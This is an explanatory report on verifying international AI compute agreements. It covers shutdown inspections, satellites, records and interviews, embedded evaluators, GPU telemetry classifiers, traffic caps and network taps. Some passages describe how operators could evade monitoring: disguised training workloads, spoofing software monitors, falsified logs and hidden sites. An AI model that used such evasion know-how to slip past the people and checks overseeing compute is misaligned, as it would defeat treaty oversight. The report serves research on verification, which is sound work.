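According to all four proposals, counting chips is feasible, but determining what the chips are being used for is much harder. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the proposals have overlapping authors. Aaron Scher worked on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the draft treaty, and Peter Barnett worked on the draft treaty and the comparison of ten methods.

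The number of visits is also a political question. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

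### Why a complete shutdown is easier to verify

An agreement that requires every chip to be off is easier to verify than one that bans only training, because any running chip is a violation and inspectors don't have to work out what it is computing. In the earlier model, inspectors who visited about once a month and recognized prohibited training one time in ten had an 18 percent chance of catching a 60-day run. Under a complete shutdown, they would recognize a violation almost every time they saw one, and the chance would rise to 86 percent.

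Seals would add a trace that ordinary chips do not leave. If inspectors locked the power breakers open and sealed them, a broken seal would remain as evidence after the training had stopped.

To confirm that the chips are idle, inspectors should disconnect the servers as well as read the main power meter. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a hall of 100,000 chips would use about 150 megawatts at full speed. If its consumption fell by 99 percent, the remaining 1.5 megawatts could be running lights and pumps, or 1,000 chips.

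Inspectors could still discover a violation too late to stop it. A hall of 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP seven hours after someone restored the power, so finding a broken seal a month later would only prove that the violation had happened. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would need cameras or alarms that alerted them at once.

These differences matter for proposals to pause AI training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, judges that the technical tools for verification are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centers could reopen once the tools were ready. The writer is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, so the survey carries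 little authority, but its conclusion follows from how much easier it is to verify that a chip is off than to verify what a running chip is doing.

A shutdown would be highly disruptive because customers would lose access to AI models, even though a pause on training doesn't require stopping inference. Governments could reduce the disruption by combining the shutdown with a compute ceiling. During a one-year pause with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 7,900 chips could keep running without being able to reach the limit, whatever software they ran. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, only 79 could. These totals cover all the chips that could work together, so the exemption would not keep much of today's AI industry open.

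AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that simple techniques could make it extremely difficult to train an unapproved model unnoticed. But the inspectors it describes would have much more access than a visitor to the server hall. They would work alongside staff, question them about their work and use AI agents to search the company's data. The two views conflict only if inspectors can see the equipment but not the company's records.

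Other proposals would change the equipment so that fewer chips have to stay off. "Plan A", a proposed deal between the United States and China, would require data centers to register and submit to inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that either country could use to halt them.

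Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan from more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The plan would take effect more slowly than a shutdown because data centers already hold many chips that can train these models.

### What satellites add

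Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes features analysts can recognize in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. A data center's main halls are very large, with flat, often pale roofs. Rows of backup generators stand close to them, and cooling towers have circular fans several feet across. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

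A series of images can also show whether construction matches an operator's account. The study examined a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground, and concluded that nobody should rely only on official timelines, permits and company statements.

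Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a data center. The study cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 criticism that analysts could hardly determine the number, type or power consumption of the chips from such images. According to the study, the images are still useful for checking visible construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Both positions seem right, which suggests using satellites to find and date buildings and inspectors to count what is inside.

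Even a search for the buildings can miss some data centers, because some sites get their power from a distant plant and operators in hot countries may put substations indoors. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 33,000 of them and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. A site that took a month to reach the same total would use only 1.5 megawatts, far below the size at which this method works well.

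Infrared images may reveal heat from a data center that looks like another kind of building. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising, but note that a state could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. Infrared should be more useful during a shutdown, because inspectors would already know where the large halls are and a restart would warm them again.

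### Records and interviews

Inspectors can learn things from a company's records that they cannot learn from its equipment. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and so 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, but its scheduler's log accounts for only 68 million. At the speed assumed earlier, the 4 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too little for an undisclosed run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enough for one several times the draft treaty's limit.

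The calculation cannot detect a falsified log, because the hours still add up if the operator records a training run as customer inference. Inspectors could compare the log with power bills, customers' invoices and engineers' messages, since a false entry is harder to keep up across several sets of records. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. Ansari rates their records as usable now, but points out that they do not cover companies that run their own chips or customers who split their work among several providers.

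Employees may know what a run was for, which inspectors cannot learn from serial numbers. Wasil and colleagues propose interviewing employees at AI developers and reviewing documents, training records and possibly code. They suggest regular in-person interviews because a government determined to cheat could stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, also lists human-led audits and whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods.

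Interviews work best when staff can speak safely. An engineer at a private company may have legal protection and other job offers, but one on a secret state project may have neither. A small team can also keep a secret more easily than a large one. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to an employee who reports a violation than to ten who say they know of none.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

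In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Unlike equipment inspectors, these evaluators study how a company trains, tests and uses its models to learn whether a model is dangerous. But they see only the work the company shows them, and nobody has asked them to check that every chip in the country is listed.

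Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that the company had begun to carry out its promise by giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the six researchers received company laptops and office space. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

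SecureBio, another evaluator and a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

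OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using saved copies of the model and records from the run. This review could reveal far more about the run than a visit to the server hall, but it would not show whether OpenAI had done another run elsewhere.

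Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

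These arrangements improve access, but they are voluntary and depend on contracts with the companies they examine. A foreign government would have little reason to accept them as proof that a treaty was working, since it did not choose the evaluators and could not send them to another site. An inspectorate could still learn from METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which lets the company protect particular secrets without letting it block the findings.

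Staff also need to feel free to talk, or interviews will be less useful to inspectors and outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

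## What instruments can show about a running cluster, and what they expose

Training takes more arithmetic per word than inference and sends far more data between servers, so instruments that measure power or network traffic could help inspectors tell the two apart. The same instruments might also reveal details of the operator's work that inspectors and their governments don't need to know.

### How training differs physically from inference

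A model answers a question by running forward passes, in which the chips multiply the input by one grid of weights after another to predict the next token. During training, the chips also compare the prediction with the right answer, then run a backward pass to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it needs two multiplications for every one in the forward pass. For a layer with weights W and input x, the forward pass computes:

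y = W × x

The backward pass starts with g, which measures how the error depends on y, and computes:

gradient for the weights = g × xᵀ

signal for the previous layer = Wᵀ × g

All three multiplications are about the same size, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. Without the backward pass, an operator would have no gradients for adjusting the weights.

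A power meter doesn't measure how many tokens a cluster has processed. Training on one million tokens takes about as much energy as inference on three million, so inspectors who know only the total energy cannot tell which took place. They need other clues, such as how power and memory use change over time.

Network traffic differs much more. Each copy of a large model runs on its own group of chips, and only copies in training have to keep combining their gradients, because otherwise they would become different models.

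Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek's R1 and its 671 billion weights. The gradients take up as much space as the weights, 1.342 terabytes, and each group of chips has to send and receive about that much at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is:

2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second

During inference, the traffic in and out of a group is mostly text. If a group has 72 GPUs, each GPU handles 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes two bytes, the traffic is:

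72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, which differ by a factor of 100,000. The step time is only an order-of-magnitude guess, but even if a step took 100 seconds, training would produce about 19,000 times as much traffic as inference.

This comparison applies only to traffic between groups. The chips within a group share one copy of the model and exchange a lot of data in both training and inference. Inspectors would therefore need to know which chips belong to each group before they could interpret a traffic reading.

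### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the gauges built into Nvidia GPUs are enough to recognize training. Once a second they recorded nine readings: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the server. None of these contains weights, training data or users' questions. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed tool that the paper cites makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

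Researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. It combines the results of 400 decision trees by vote. Each tree checks a series of features, such as average power and how regularly the readings rise and fall. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at deciding whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from a training job, and almost as accurate with five seconds.

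After training on eight of the GPU models, it was also at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth, so inspectors might not have to retrain it whenever a manufacturer releases a new chip.

In the paper's abstract, the 98.2 percent figure covers the whole collection, including disguised training, but in the results section it is a baseline without disguises. Disguising a workload lowered detection, to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases that the classifier had not seen before.

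Even a small error rate could make most alarms false in a large data center where few jobs are training. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the stretches that were not training and recognized 98.9 percent of those that were. Suppose inspectors applied it once to each of 10,000 jobs, of which 10 were training. It would probably catch all 10 but would also raise about 306 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms and look for thousands of chips that the classifier flagged for days. That would reduce random errors, but it would not help with a legitimate job that resembled training all day.

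The experiments were also small, using at most eight GPUs at a time and about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five GPU-minutes per run. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training categories does not include reinforcement learning, in which training and inference are already hard to distinguish.

The results depend on readings that nobody can falsify. A cloud company monitoring a customer can meet this condition more easily, because it controls the machines and can take the readings itself. But international inspectors would be monitoring the owner, who controls all the software and could send them invented numbers.

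Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for three protections. The monitor must read the gauges through a path the owner's software cannot alter. The hardware must sign the readings with a secret key, so that nobody can replace them with old readings from a permitted job. The system must check at start-up that the monitoring program is genuine. The study assumed these protections rather than building them, so it shows how well authentic readings can identify training, which is only part of what inspectors need.

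Inspectors could put their own sealed meters on some racks to expose invented power figures, though the meters would not expose invented figures for memory use. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a desktop computer. For 49 workloads, they compared the power that the GPU reported with measurements from a smart plug at the wall.

### Limiting traffic between servers

Inspectors would need less expertise to interpret a limit on network traffic than to interpret a classifier's output. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. When they trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second.

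They then ran three models that generated text, images and video. Traffic stayed below 1 megabyte a second once the models had loaded. Text needed about 10 kilobytes a second, while image generation peaked at about 700, so negotiators would have to consider the customers' work when setting the cap.

The researchers also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to reduce communication. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging results with the other. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected easily.

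A cap would slow large models the most. R1's gradients, like its weights, would take more than 15 days to send. If the chips exchanged gradients every 500 steps, at 10 seconds per step, they would train for 83 minutes and then wait more than 15 days, making the run about 270 times slower. If a future method needed an exchange only every 5,000 steps and compressed the data to a quarter of its size, the run would be about eight times slower, provided the model still learned well. Negotiators would have to revise the cap as training methods improved.

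The cap also does not limit training inside a single group of chips. At the speed assumed for the compute ceilings, 72 chips would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 110 years to reach 10²⁶. A traffic cap could therefore help enforce a high compute limit, but it would need other measures too if the limit were low or the groups were large.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge weaknesses in their prototype. Four GPUs on ordinary Ethernet are a poor substitute for a production cluster, and the test did not include non-AI work such as weather simulation. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a cap might not prevent it. A cap also might not prevent methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights.

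The most serious problem is that the monitor was software running on the operator's own machines. The researchers call this version "trivially spoofable" and recommend it only for building confidence within a country. A physical limiter that inspectors could examine and seal would be more useful between rival states. The researchers report that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors.

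### From chip logs to network taps

Inspectors can't tell from power readings or a traffic cap which model a cluster is running. Shavit's 2023 proposal, an early attempt at a solution, relied on records made by the chips. Firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in a chip's memory, and the developer would keep the training data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the developer's records, and repeat parts of the training to check that the records were genuine. Governments would also track who owned the chips.

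Later proposals still involve fingerprinting the work and repeating samples of it, but some no longer rely on the chip to keep the record, because a government might suspect that a rival had tampered with the chip's firmware or design. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of trace elements inside them, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

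Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead places recording devices, called network taps, on the cables. The taps calculate hashes, which are short codes derived from larger pieces of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the data from the hash. The system would work as follows:

1. A splitter copies the light in the optical fiber that connects a group of servers to the outside. The tap calculates hashes of all the data that passes.
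2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data and a list of the jobs they came from.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the claimed job again and compare the result with the recorded one. They also check whether the job broke a rule, for example by using a model that nobody had approved.
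5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the building, such as confirmation that the sample passed.

The hashes would leave a lasting trace, which ordinary chips do not. An operator could not change the data later without changing the hash, and would not know in advance which records the inspectors would choose. As with serial numbers, about 300 random checks would probably be enough to expose an operator who had falsified 1 percent of the records, provided the computers detected every false record they checked.

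Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. GPUs may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, so an honest operator's result may not exactly match a repeat of the same job.

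Engineers can control the order of the arithmetic or accept small differences in the results. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that produced identical results on several Nvidia GPUs by controlling the order. Accepting differences is simpler but makes the check less strict.

A larger mismatch could be due to cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn beforehand which false alarms are common and to agree on how to investigate an alarm. Otherwise an operator could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, or a government could treat a malfunction as a treaty violation.

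Taps also miss work that never crosses the tapped cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, aim to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of that work out through those cables. Their approach should be better at stopping a newly trained model, whose weights may take up more than a terabyte, than a short answer to one question.

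Wiping a cluster's memory and proving that nothing remains would ensure that no hidden model survived. Anything the operator loaded afterwards would have to travel past the taps. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a complete wipe would take about 24 hours on Nvidia's GB200 because disks write slowly. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes for one tray of chips, but the operator could then keep a model on the disks.

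The cost of the taps depends partly on where they go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, describes placing them on a data center's external connections or on the cables inside it. The system overview places them on the links out of each group of servers, because the traffic within a group is much heavier and more expensive to tap. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the added equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

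Inspectors would still need to visit sites that use these devices. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the building and what equipment they touch, and random inspections of the optical parts, the seals and the origin of each device. Inspectors are much better at this work than at guessing what a GPU is computing.

### Six layers of verification

If inspectors relied on one technology, an operator who defeated it could cheat freely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The proposal is based on existing research, original analysis and 18 expert interviews.

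| Layer | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices check traffic between chips against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and other measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Researchers still have to solve technical problems, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
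| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The layers would have to establish that the declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work. To verify the declared work, inspectors check that the operator produced its models and their outputs as claimed, then test whether the models meet the requirements. Ruling out undeclared work includes accounting for all the computing at known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

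Several imperfect layers can work well together if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only about 1.6 percent of the time. But some failures would affect several layers at once. A secret site full of unmonitored chips would escape every tap and sensor installed elsewhere, and a small, loyal staff would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programs.

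Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with each technical obstacle they identified, which is encouraging but still far from a working system. They expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### What engineers have built

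Some of this equipment had reached the prototype stage by the summer of 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published shortly after July 28, describes a pilot system under construction that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The system uses DiFR, which checks a model's output despite small numerical differences between runs. The company was also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

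The same article describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, attacks the verification equipment, and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than letting developers choose the attacks on their own product, but the article reports no results.

Other parts of the system seem less advanced. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates a network tap in software, relays a progress report in which Amodo graded 17 areas of work. It lists four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so the breakdown contains at least one mistake, but it suggests that most of the work was not started or not on track.

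The prototypes are evidence that engineers can build individual devices. A treaty would require many such devices to work together in a rival's data centers for years, while the rival looked for ways to defeat them.

### Whether better monitoring reveals too much

A government might reject a monitoring system because it works well. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman examine the trade-off between transparency and security that also underlies Vaynman and Volpe's theory. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Daley argued in August 2026 that better monitoring also reveals more. If so, better instruments will not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach.

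An inspector who measured the traffic between servers and saw a group of chips send 1.34 terabytes at every step could conclude that the cluster was training a model. But the inspector could also divide that figure by two bytes per weight and estimate that the model had 671 billion weights. The timing of the steps would give some idea of the cluster's speed. A competitor would value both estimates, and an intelligence agency might want to know when a rival's largest training run had started or finished.

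One way to limit what instruments expose is to use content-blind readings, which measure the physical effects of computing without recording the data. Rahman and Tajdari present their nine readings as privacy-preserving for this reason. These readings protect weights and users' questions well, but they still show how busy the chips are. More detailed physical measurements can reveal much more. In a 2022 study that Rahman and Tajdari cite, researchers worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second are probably too infrequent for that, so an agreement should limit how often instruments take readings as well as what they measure.

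Network taps need a different safeguard because the data they handle include the content of the traffic. Cankaya proposes that both sides take part in the analysis without having to trust the same chip. Each side would bring its own computers to the isolated room, and their results would have to match before anything left it. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts, such as fused-glass splitters, which they could examine under a microscope.

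The operator would also receive a copy of everything the inspectors' tap sent out, and could recalculate the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. It could also change the timing of the signals in case the timing carried a hidden message. An inspector's device could still leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so Cankaya suggests limiting the number of unexplained faults.

The history of nuclear arms control is a reason for caution. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to verify nuclear treaties, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design tries to avoid the need for a shared chip, but it must repeat the work of modern AI models, which is a much more complicated job.

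Inspectors could also agree to receive only narrow answers, such as whether a sample followed the rules. Amodo Design recommends defining a small set of claims that outsiders can check while the operator withholds its weights, training data and customers' data. Limited-frequency unannounced access at enrichment plants and managed access at chemical sites similarly let inspectors check what they need while the host protects other secrets.

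A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. At two bytes each, R1's weights contain about 10¹³ bits, so even a million answers a day would take more than 29,000 years to reveal them all. But some valuable secrets take only a few bits to reveal. Inspectors who chose their own questions might learn a model's approximate size from fewer than ten answers, so the two sides would need to agree on the questions in advance.

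Together, these replies weaken Daley's argument about what inspectors learn. Inspectors could learn less about the operator's work from a tap than from a power meter, even if the tap collected far more evidence. The argument remains strong about what could go wrong, because the tap and the isolated computers would handle the data the operator most wants to protect. A flaw in the recomputation system could expose customers' conversations or the model itself, whereas a flawed power meter might reveal how hard the chips were working.

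Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to very large projects, vetting the devices thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action the equipment can carry out. Whether two rival governments would accept the remaining risk probably depends on how long the equipment has withstood serious attacks and how much each government fears what the other might train without verification.
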